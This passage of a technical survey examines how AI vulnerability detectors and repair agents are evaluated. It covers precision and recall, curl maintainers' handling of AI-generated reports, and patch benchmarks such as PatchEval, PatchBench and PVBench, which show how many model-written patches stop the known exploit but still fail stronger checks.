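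Tools missed flaws mainly because they didn't identify which of a project's own functions were relevant. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for calls that allocate memory but overlooked the Linux function `nlmsg_new`, so they missed a memory leak. When Li and colleagues supplied lists of each project's allocation and release functions, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL.

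Many false warnings came from the same missing information. In the media project gpac, 4,827 of CodeQL's 6,345 warnings were about missing NULL checks on functions that, by the project's conventions, never return NULL. Claude Code reported a leak in a Linux function that returns early without releasing memory, but the function that calls it releases that memory.

Across all tools, Li and colleagues attribute 63% of false warnings to treating harmless code as security-relevant and 15% to missing context from other functions. These totals are a poor guide to any one tool, because IRIS with an older model, GPT-4, produced 44% of the false warnings in the first group. For Claude Code, the shares were 42% and 19%.

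### A model as the judge of warnings

Li and colleagues had Codex decide whether each of 6,442 warnings was real, because manually reviewing 355 had taken them more than 150 hours. They then checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and found that 94.4% were right. Weighting this sample to match the full set of warnings raises the estimated accuracy to 98.2%.

Codex's error rate of 1.8% is low enough to show that most tools raise mostly false alarms. Its count of real flaws is less reliable, because real flaws are rare here too. Codex labelled only 546 warnings as real, while the error rate implies about 120 wrong verdicts. If most of those were false alarms that Codex had accepted, they would make up about a fifth of the 546.

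Codex also judged its own warnings, and a model that misreads code once may misread it the same way again. The manual check should have caught most such cases, because it covered up to five verdicts of each kind per tool and project, and Codex rarely issued more warnings than that. Accuracy figures for each tool would show whether Codex repeated its mistakes.

Whether Codex or Claude Code is cheaper also depends on whether cost is measured per warning or per apparently real flaw. Claude Code cost less per warning ($1.77 against $2.93), but Codex cost less per apparently real flaw (about $3.70 against about $8.30). An average project cost $5.38 with Codex and $9.67 with Claude Code. RepoAudit with an older Claude model averaged $173 per project and once reached $1,248.

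Checking the warnings probably costs more than producing them. The manual review took about 25 minutes per warning, although this included working out why the false ones were wrong. At that pace, a person would need about 55 hours to check Claude Code's 131 warnings, which came from a scan that cost about $230.

### What curl's maintainers receive

In practice, the maintainers of open-source software do much of this checking. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations. In one week of December 2025, the project received twelve reports through the platform HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. Several were "slop", or AI-generated junk.

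Such reports led curl to stop paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. By April, the junk reports had largely stopped (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Nearly every report now involved AI, and reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. The project confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

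Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' workload. About five in six still don't describe a vulnerability, and a detailed, plausible report probably takes longer to reject than an obviously bad one. In October, with its main maintainers overloaded, curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg hopes this will let more people share the work.

Three batches of findings came from work connected with AI laboratories. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) covers a report from Anthropic's Mythos model. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, mentions a week-long search by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers the largest batch, which came from an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects.

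| Batch | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 at that date | – |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

Precision for the November batch is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if any real bug does. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but that far too many presented bugs as vulnerabilities. The 11% also reflects a change in the oracle. The curl project had recently tightened its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, so the same reports might have scored higher a year earlier.

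### Anthropic's own count

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
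| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% is close to the 91% of curl's November findings that were real bugs, though it seems to contradict curl's 11%. The firms decide whether a bug is real, and their count includes already reported bugs and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the figure only a proxy for impact.

The rate also can't be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because the firms have reviewed only a sixth of them and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review.

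Severity ratings are less reliable than the verdicts on whether a bug is real. By May, outside reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but Anthropic reported that only 62.4% kept a high or critical rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

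Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's rate of real findings, because in September Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence, because fixes take time and a withdrawn entry may be a known bug or one whose details somebody edited, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Duplicates do matter to maintainers, though, because three reports of one bug can all count as real but lead to a single fix.

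None of these totals measures recall, because none includes the flaws a system missed. The number of confirmed flaws shows that a system can find real ones, and dividing it by the number of reports gives precision. At best, later discoveries give a rough upper limit on recall. A month after the Mythos result, curl had eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Mythos missed most of these if they were already in the code it examined.

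### Building the exploit first

A detection system can avoid many false alarms by making an attack work before it reports anything. Suppose it can build a working exploit for a share s of the real flaws it finds, and a share g of its false alarms pass the exploit test by mistake. If precision was P before this step, then

```
new precision = s × P / (s × P + g × (1 - P))
new recall    = s × r
```

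Keeping 75% of the true alarms (s = 0.75) and 1% of the false alarms (g = 0.01) would raise the detector's precision at 1% prevalence from 0.14 to 0.92 and lower its recall from 0.80 to 0.60.

OpenAnt has two steps of this kind. In the first, a model plays a remote attacker who has only a browser and no administrator's password, and it must find a way to harm someone other than itself. This step cut the number of flagged functions from 376 to 190. In the second, for each remaining function, a model writes an exploit and a small isolated environment to run it in, with up to three more attempts if the set-up fails. The exploit worked for 144 of the 190 functions (76%).

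The other 46 may still be real flaws. Only 13 clearly failed to reproduce, while 32 ended in an error or an inconclusive result. Success also varied by type of flaw, with exploits working for 16 of 18 findings that involved reading or writing files outside the permitted folder, but only 2 of 6 that involved exhausting a server's resources. Korda and Evron note that race conditions, and flaws that need several services working together, are hard to reproduce in an automatic test.

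The simulated attacker may also cause real flaws to be discarded. OpenAnt flagged 28 functions in OpenSSL and kept 3. Assuming that an attacker has only a browser is reasonable for a website but not for a cryptographic library, which other programs call in many different ways.

Even when an exploit works, the flaw may not be real, because the model writes both the attack and the environment, and it may set up the software less securely than anyone would in practice. OpenAnt counts a flaw as confirmed when the exploit's output indicates success, without a person checking it, so some of the 144 confirmed flaws may be false alarms.

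Memory errors suit this approach best because a sanitizer can detect them without relying on a model's judgment. *Revelio* (2026) covers only memory errors in C and C++ code. It first uses cheap models to review code broadly and miss fewer flaws, then uses stronger models and deterministic checks to remove false alarms.

Requiring only a crash or a sanitizer report loses fewer flaws than requiring a full takeover. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, a use-after-free, in which the program keeps using memory it has already released. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg writes that the team confirmed the flaw within hours. To run their own code through the flaw, an attacker needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular sequence of memory allocations, which differs between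 systems. Most attempts would only crash the program, so a pipeline that required a takeover could easily have discarded this flaw.

A reproducer shows that the reported behaviour occurs, but maintainers still have to decide whether it matters. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 findings, all with reproducers, and the maintainers judged that 40 were not vulnerabilities. Many AI-found problems in curl involve combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

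## What counts as a successful patch

Once maintainers confirm a flaw, a language model can write the patch. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey of automated repair, call a patch effective if it fixes the vulnerability, introduces no new bugs and preserves what the program did before. Automatic tests can't fully establish any of these, so benchmarks run some selection of simpler checks.

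### Seven checks, from weakest to strongest

The table uses the logging function `record`. Each bad patch would pass the check in its own row and every check above it.

| Check | A bad patch that still passes |
| --- | --- |
| The patch applies to the code | Adds a line with a syntax error |
| The program builds | Changes only a comment |
| The known PoC no longer works | Deletes the call that writes to the log |
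| Existing tests pass | Blocks only messages with the exact text of the PoC |
| New attack variants fail | Silently drops every message that contains a line break |
| Behaviour on ordinary input matches a reference patch | Fixes `record` but not another function that writes to the same log |
| An expert finds the root cause fixed | Contains a mistake that the expert overlooks |

Even the weakest check rejects some patches, because models often get line numbers or surrounding context wrong. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 23 Python CVEs, first tries to apply each patch with a tool that requires an exact match, then with one that tolerates small errors in position. With the strict tool alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's successful repairs would have fallen from five to four and DeepSeek V3's from three to one.

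A successful build rules out more errors in some languages than in others. A Java compiler rejects an undefined variable, but Python usually reports one only when the faulty line runs. For this reason, *Vul4Py* (2026), another benchmark for Python repair, doesn't report a compilation rate.

The PoC check is meaningful only if the PoC worked before the patch. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) dropped 5 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a set of C programs because their tests already passed on the unpatched code, so even an empty patch would have counted as a repair.

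Existing tests show whether the patch broke behavior the developers thought to test. They rarely contain attacks, so a patch can pass them and still leave the proof-of-concept exploit working.

Testing a patch against new attack variants reveals whether it fits one input too closely, and comparing it with a reference patch reveals changes in behaviour that no existing test covers. For example, a patch that drops messages with line breaks stops every forged log entry, but it also loses genuine error reports that run over several lines, and it lets anyone avoid being logged by adding a line break. These two checks cut the top scores on PatchBench by about half.

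The reference patch can be wrong too. The survey by Li, Shezan and colleagues cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% introducing a new one. Expert review can catch such cases, but it is slow and experts disagree. Of the 79 papers in the same survey, 56 use manual checks, alone or with other methods.

### Similarity to the developers' patch

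Some papers don't run the patch at all and compare its text with the developers' fix. Suppose the developers fixed `record` with the first line below and a model proposed the other two:

```python
# Developers' fix
msg = msg.replace("\r", " ").replace("\n", " ")

# Candidate A
msg = msg.replace("\n", " ")

# Candidate B
msg = " ".join(msg.splitlines())
```

Candidate A leaves lone carriage returns in the message. Candidate B removes every kind of line break and doesn't change ordinary one-line messages, so it is a valid fix. An exact-match rule rejects both. A similarity metric such as CodeBLEU, which measures how much two pieces of code overlap, would probably score A well above B, although only B works.

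*PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go, also used language models to judge whether a patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. The models often overlooked syntax errors, and superficial resemblance misled them. One advantage of text comparison is that it doesn't require building the old software. PatchEval has developers' patches for 1,000 CVEs but a working test environment for only 230.

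### "Plausible", "successful" and "correct"

Papers use words such as "plausible" and "successful" for different sets of checks. *A Case Study of LLM for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2024) calls a patch plausible if it compiles and passes both functional and security tests. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) calls a patch successful if it compiles and passes tests that reproduce the vulnerability, and does not check ordinary behaviour separately. *SCPatcher* (2026), which repairs smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), counts a contract as fixed if static analysis confirms that the vulnerability is gone.

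| Source | Word | What the patch has to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tran and colleagues | Plausible | PoC |
| Tran and colleagues | Successful | PoC and functional tests |
| *Vul4Py* | Plausible | PoC and functional tests |
| *Vul4Py* | Correct | PoC, functional tests, and two authors' judgment that it is equivalent to the human fix |
| Garg and Degiovanni | Successful | Compilation and PoC |

A patch that stops the PoC but breaks the functional tests is "plausible" in one paper, "successful" in another and neither in a third.

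The names of the tests vary as well. Most papers use "proof of concept" and "proof of vulnerability" interchangeably, but *VulnRepairEval* reserves the first for a complete exploit and the second for a minimal trigger. In the 2024 case study, the "security tests" are the ordinary functional tests run with sanitizers on, so they will miss a memory error that only unusual input can trigger.

### Rates per patch and rates per vulnerability

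A repair tool may generate many candidate patches for one flaw. In their 2025 survey, Hu and colleagues use five rates, three of which count patches and two of which count vulnerabilities:

```
Per candidate patch:
  application rate = patches that apply / all candidate patches
  compilation rate = patches that compile / all candidate patches
  test pass rate   = patches that pass the tests / all candidate patches

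Per vulnerability:
  consistency rate = vulnerabilities with at least one patch that
                     matches the developers' / all vulnerabilities
  success rate     = vulnerabilities with at least one patch that is
                     equivalent to the developers' / all vulnerabilities
```

The survey's own term for the application rate is "restoration rate".

The two kinds of rate can rank tools differently. Suppose two tools each generate 50 patches for each of 10 vulnerabilities. Tool A's patches all pass the tests for two vulnerabilities and all fail for the other eight. For each of eight vulnerabilities, 2 of Tool B's 50 patches pass.

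| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches that pass | 100 of 500 (20%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Vulnerabilities with a passing patch | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

As with pass@k, tool B's higher score helps only a team that has a reliable way to pick out the good patches.

Li, Shezan and colleagues report success per vulnerability. For models whose output varies, they count a vulnerability as repaired if any one of three patches passes. If each patch had an independent 20% chance of passing, this rule would give a success rate of 49%.

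Researchers also have to decide how to count failures at an earlier stage, such as compilation. *SCPatcher* reports two repair rates. The first divides the number of fixed contracts by the number that compile after the repair, and the second divides it by the total number of contracts. If 60 of 100 contracts compile and 45 of those are fixed, the rates are 75% and 45%. Users can judge how often the tool will help only from the second rate.

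### VulnRepairEval and cases with no patch

Wang and colleagues built VulnRepairEval by narrowing 449 CVEs to 23, each with a working exploit. A model receives the vulnerable file without being told what is wrong with it, and it may answer that no change is necessary. The exploit then runs in two containers that differ only in the patch. A repair counts, without any functional tests, if the exploit works in the unpatched container and fails in the patched one. Wang and colleagues describe this result as necessary but not sufficient for a real fix.

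In September 2025 the best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 5 of the 23 CVEs (21.7%). DeepSeek R1 repaired four, and four models repaired none. With so few CVEs, the margin of error on the top score is about 17 percentage points.

The score depends as much on finding the flaw as on fixing it. For the six reasoning models the paper examines most closely, 57% to 78% of attempts failed because the model didn't identify the vulnerable code.

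DeepSeek V3 shows why cases with no patch have to stay in the denominator. It produced no patch for 20 of the 23 CVEs, but all three of its patches worked:

| DeepSeek V3 | Patches written | Repairs | Share of all CVEs | Share of patches written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 3 | 3 | 13% | 100% |
| With SWE-agent | 17 | 6 | 26% | 35% |

SWE-agent is a program that lets a model explore and edit a codebase over several steps. It doubled the number of repairs, but a score that counted every patch written, whether or not it worked, would have fallen by nearly two thirds.

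The six repairs also may not have removed the underlying flaws, even though they blocked the exploits in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek V3 tended to filter the input instead of changing the program's logic.

### PatchEval under different conditions

PatchEval's 230 testable CVEs each come with a PoC. Wei and colleagues allowed two hours to get each PoC working and left out CVEs that took longer, so flaws that are hard to reproduce are probably under-represented. A successful repair has to stop the PoC and pass the functional tests. In the standard setting, the model gets one attempt and receives the vulnerable function, a description of the CVE and its CWE, and an earlier fix for the same type of weakness.

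In November 2025, the best of 13 systems, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 53 CVEs (23.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own repaired 52 for about a fiftieth of the price. The functional tests affect the ranking as well as the scores. DeepSeek V3 stopped more PoCs than DeepSeek R1 (53 versus 47) but made fewer successful repairs (41 versus 44).

On average, the systems repaired 32.5% of the flaws that the developers had fixed by changing one to five lines, but only 7.7% of those that had needed more than 20 changed lines. The same systems would score much higher on a benchmark with mostly small fixes.

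Wei and colleagues also varied what the model received, and the score changed far more than it did between models:

| CVEs repaired, out of 230 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-agent with Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard setting | 52 (23%) | 53 (23%) |
| Exact lines to change also given | 62 (27%) | – |
| No CVE or CWE details, no example fix | 29 (13%) | 30 (13%) |
| Vulnerable function not given | – | 32 (14%) |
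| Standard setting plus feedback, five rounds | 122 (53%) | 105 (46%) |
| Standard setting plus feedback, ten rounds | 134 (58%) | – |

A hint about a flaw's location helps only if it is right. When a hint pointed three models to a line more than five lines from the flaw, the average number of repairs fell from 46 to 43. A hint about the type of flaw is less reliable. In VulnRepairEval, it helped two models slightly and made DeepSeek V3 worse.

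Feedback has by far the largest effect. After a failed attempt, the model receives details of what went wrong, such as a compiler error or a PoC that still works, and tries again. It therefore gets both more information and more attempts, and the results don't separate their effects. Extra attempts alone would probably account for part of the gain, because the 13 systems together repaired 98 CVEs with one attempt each, nearly twice as many as the best single system.

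The PoC that supplies the feedback also determines the score. A model can therefore keep adjusting its patch until that one attack fails, much as an analyser-guided method can revise code until the warnings stop. The functional tests can catch patches that block the attack by breaking the program's normal functions, but they don't show whether a slightly different attack would succeed.

Giving a repair system the PoC is realistic when whoever reported the flaw supplied one, as OSS Scanner did for curl, but often there is none. Tran and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of 75,807 CVEs in which only 4.1% had a public exploit within a year of disclosure. To measure how much a PoC helps, they ran LoopRepair, a system designed to use one, on 35 vulnerabilities in C programs. Using GPT-5.6-Luna, it repaired 17 with the PoC and 11 without it. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it repaired 18 with the PoC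 and 16 without it.

### Results from October 2026

Tran and colleagues' own system, ExploreRepair, has the highest published PatchEval score so far. It receives the location of the vulnerable function but no description of the flaw and no PoC. One agent traces how the function connects to the rest of the project, another works out what the developers intended, and a third tries to write its own exploit. Each proposes a patch, and further agents combine the proposals into one. None of the agents see the benchmark's tests.

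ExploreRepair repaired 71.6% of the CVEs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 39.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 23.0% from 2025, because they cover only 169 of the 230 CVEs. Tran and colleagues dropped 54 that lacked a PoC or a functional test suite, and seven whose tests didn't compile. All 230 are supposed to have a PoC, so the 54 presumably lacked functional tests, and their original scores may have depended on the PoC alone.

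The change of test set can't explain most of the improvement, though. The 71.6% corresponds to 121 repairs, so even if ExploreRepair had failed on all 61 missing CVEs, its score would still be 53%. In the 2025 study's closest setting, which provided the function but no details of the flaw, the best system repaired 21%.

Much of the gain comes from newer models and from letting them work as agents. A single agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already reached 57.4%. Some of the gain may also come from models recalling fixes they saw in training, since the CVEs and their fixes have been public since 2025 or earlier. This could happen even with the reference patches removed and the network cut off, because those measures only prevent a model from looking up a fix.

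The result also shows that a system can come close to an any-of-three score without using the benchmark to pick the winning patch. At least one of the three exploring agents produced a successful patch for 72.2% of the CVEs, while the best single agent did so for 59.8%. ExploreRepair submitted one patch per CVE and reached 71.6%, partly because it repaired 11 flaws that none of the three agents had repaired on its own.

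### Two criteria that each accepted 36 of 45 patches

Developers who fix a flaw in the newest version of a program often have to adapt the fix to older versions, which is called backporting. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that automate it. Each tool's developers had used their own data and definition of success. Under common rules, PortGPT, an agent built on GPT-4o, fell from a reported 89.2% to 80.5%. Mystique, which had originally been scored on how closely the text of its patches matched the reference, fell from 92.4% to 14.7%. Differences in the data explain some of these drops, but the common rules were also stricter because they required every changed function and file to be right.

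Yang and colleagues could apply two criteria to the same patches in 45 cases. The first, agreement with the reference patch, requires the patched code either to be identical to the reference apart from comments and spacing, or to make similar changes in the same places, with differences that reviewers judge harmless. The second, execution, requires the PoC to fail and the developers' test to pass. Missing patches and failed builds count as failures under both.

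PortGPT scored 36 out of 45, or 80%, on each criterion, but they didn't accept the same 36 patches:

| | Passes in execution | Fails in execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the reference | 35 | 1 |
| Doesn't agree | 1 | 8 |

The patch that matched the reference but failed in execution came from the easiest group, where the original fix needs no changes. All twelve patches in that group matched the reference exactly. The comparison ignores some files, such as tests and configuration, so a patch can match in every file compared and still not work in the finished program. The patch that passed in execution but did not match the reference may be a valid alternative, or a bad fix that one PoC and one test did not expose.

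Human judgment was not fully reliable either. In the wider study, reviewers independently assessed 315 functions that differed from the reference and agreed on 76.5% of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.54).

Feedback helped much less here than on PatchEval. Yang and colleagues let PortGPT revise five of its nine failed patches for up to four rounds, and the number of patches that passed in execution rose from 36 to 37. There were probably few easy failures left to fix, since PortGPT starts from a correct fix for another version.

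Exact matching alone would have accepted only 32 of the 45 patches, and the shortfall was concentrated in the hardest cases. Of the 12 patches for fixes that needed structural changes, it accepted 2, while each of the other two criteria accepted 6.

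## Patches that stop the known attack and still fail

In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library used throughout the Maven build system, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. The fix stopped the reported attack, but a slightly different attack kept working for more than nine years. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, trace the problem to these lines:

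```java
File f = FileUtils.resolveFile(dir, entryName);
...
new FileOutputStream(f);
```

The first line works out where a file from the archive should go, and the last opens that location for writing. Nothing checks that `f` is inside `dir`, so a file in the archive named `../escape.txt` would be written to the folder above `dir`. Security researchers call this attack "zip slip".

The 2016 fix added a check just after the first line, which rejected a file unless its full path started with the full path of `dir`. If `dir` is `/tmp/x/target`, the check gives these results:

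| Name in the archive | Where the file lands | Starts with `/tmp/x/target`? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Yes | Written, correctly |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | No | Rejected, correctly |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Yes | Written outside the folder |

The third file lands in a neighbouring folder whose name also begins with "target". Java's `startsWith` compares characters, not folder names, so the check lets it through. In 2025 the developers replaced the check with this one:

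```java
if (!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
    && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath))
```

The new check requires the path to start with `/tmp/x/target/`, including the final slash, so it rejects `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. By then someone had found the gap independently, and it has its own identifier, CVE-2025-67030.

As with Django's first log injection fix, testing only the original attack would have suggested that the patch worked. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often patches written by language models stop the known attack but still fail.

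### How PatchBench makes and checks its tasks

A program often crashes far from the mistake that causes the crash. In the language mruby, a compiler translates each program and a virtual machine runs the result. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In CVE-2022-1276, the compiler used the wrong limit for one kind of assignment and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have.

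The developers corrected the limit in the compiler, while a coding agent added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred. Shen and colleagues explain that the check stopped the reported crash, which came from assigning to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still read out of bounds. If the first argument was a real array, the check passed and the program silently used the wrong arguments.

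That flaw comes from *SEC-bench*, an automatically built benchmark. It has 300 repair tasks in C and C++, and a patch passes if it stops a single PoC. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. But 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions on the stack, yet 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still changed a function on it.

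Shen and colleagues therefore built PatchBench, released in September 2026, from flaws that an agent can't locate just by reading the crash report. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 CWEs. They made each task in four steps:

1. They took a past vulnerability with a working PoC and kept it only if the developers' fix was outside the crash stack. They also compared the calls in progress when the program first reached the fix location with those in progress at the crash, and required that at most half of all these functions appear in both lists.
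2. They reversed the developers' fix, which gave them an edit that puts the flaw back. They then searched the project's history for the newest version where this edit still applied and the PoC still caused the same error.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function. The developers' original patch no longer fits this code.
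4. They wrote a reference patch by hand, starting from the developers' fix. They removed unrelated edits and dropped the task if the original fix had missed the cause. One "fix" in the graphics library Skia had only changed how the program interpreted the test input, so the PoC no longer triggered the overflow.

Two fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of altered inputs, tested the patches. The first follows the path of the original attack and then branches off, and the second explores more widely. Each ran for ten minutes per task. The first found a median of 33 new attack inputs per vulnerability, and the second found 4.

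An input is an attack variant if it triggers the target error in the vulnerable program but not in the program with the reference patch. It is ordinary if it causes no memory error in either program. To solve a task, an agent's patch must stop every attack variant. On ordinary inputs, it must cause no memory errors and give the same output as the reference patch. It must also pass every unit test the reference patch passes.

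### Results for 11 agents

The agents could run the PoC on their own patches but had no web access. Three of them, Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, come from the leading teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Each agent had a budget of $5 per task, except Atlantis, which had up to $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once.

| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all attack variants | Keeps ordinary behaviour | Solved |
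| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
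| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Testing patches against the PoC alone overstates success by a factor of 1.83 on average. The two middle columns also overstate the agents' success if read separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and RoboDuck preserve ordinary behaviour more often than they stop the PoC, probably because a program that an agent has hardly changed still works normally.

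The order of the agents also changes. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth at stopping the PoC but eighth at solving tasks, while OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash moves from eighth to sixth. GPT-5's 18-point lead over Gemini under the PoC check disappears, though the two are only about four tasks apart in the second ranking, which is too close to show that Gemini is better.

Money isn't the main limit. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget to $25, Codex's score rose only to 61.5%, which it had already reached at $15. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks.

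The factor of 1.83 probably doesn't apply to vulnerabilities in general, though. PatchBench includes only flaws with a fix outside the crash stack, the flaws for which a check at the crash site is most likely to be wrong. In *SEC-bench*, fewer than a third of the tasks involve such flaws.

### Four ways to fail

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original PoC but failed the other checks. Shen and colleagues examined such patches from several agents and found four patterns:

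- The patch adds a check near the crash, and the flaw remains reachable by another route. This was the most common pattern, with 41 of Codex's 81 failures. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one array just before the program overflowed it, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays.
- The patch stops the attacks but leaves the program's results wrong, or makes them wrong. Assimp, a library for 3D models, had a loop that skipped some faces of a model without moving its counter forward. Claude Code gave the loop a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed how many faces the program returned.
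- The patch deletes the feature. In the network analyser nDPI, Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections.
- The patch rejects too much. The new check covers the attack but also blocks valid input. This was less common, because most of the agents' checks were too narrow.

PatchBench's own checks also miss some bad patches. Manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches and 6.8% of the Atlantis patches that had passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed. Excluding them would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%. Fuzzing can't cover every path through a program, and these patches also changed parts of the program's state that the test inputs never exercised.

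Attack variants may also fail to show which of two tools writes better patches. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared Codex with their own agent, Kumushi, on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++. The two were statistically indistinguishable on the PoC, the existing tests and fuzzed attack variants. Experts then compared the patches for 144 flaws without knowing which tool had written them. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68, Codex's for 39 and neither for 37. Unlike PatchBench's checks, the automatic checks in this study didn't compare the patched program's output with its output under a reference patch. That comparison might have revealed some of the difference.

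### Tests that the developers added with the fix

Fuzzing takes time and works best for flaws that crash the program. Developers often add a new test when they fix a bug, and using these tests as extra checks takes less work. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called PVBench from 209 fixes that came with such tests, drawn from 20 projects.

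One example concerns PHP's `range` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. To decide whether to treat the endpoints as text, the function added up their type codes. Some combinations gave a misleading sum, so the function read a non-text value as text and crashed PHP. The developers changed the function to check each type separately. A repair tool instead made the function report an error whenever either endpoint wasn't text.

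Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows one endpoint to be a number and the other a string, so `range(9.9, '0')` should return a list of ten numbers counting down from 9.9. The developers' new test checks for exactly that list, and the tool's patch fails it.

Yu and colleagues ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times on every flaw. The tools produced 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of them (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. Using only the PoC and existing tests therefore overstated success by a factor of about 1.7. This is close to the figure from PatchBench, even though the checks here included functional tests as well as the PoC.

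For 28% of the flaws, the tools produced patches that passed the older checks but none that passed the new tests. Rerunning the tools and accepting whatever passed the older checks would never have given a good patch for these flaws.

Yu and colleagues then read all 1,702 patches that had passed everything. They judged 74% equivalent to the developers' fix and another 16% correct but slower or less clear. The other 10% were wrong because they used improvised ways to get around a check in the program. If every patch that failed the new tests was also wrong, about 52% of the original 2,952 were correct.

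Those models date from 2025. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* applies the same kind of test to newer ones, on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust:

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests | Share of PoC-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 44% |
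| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33% |

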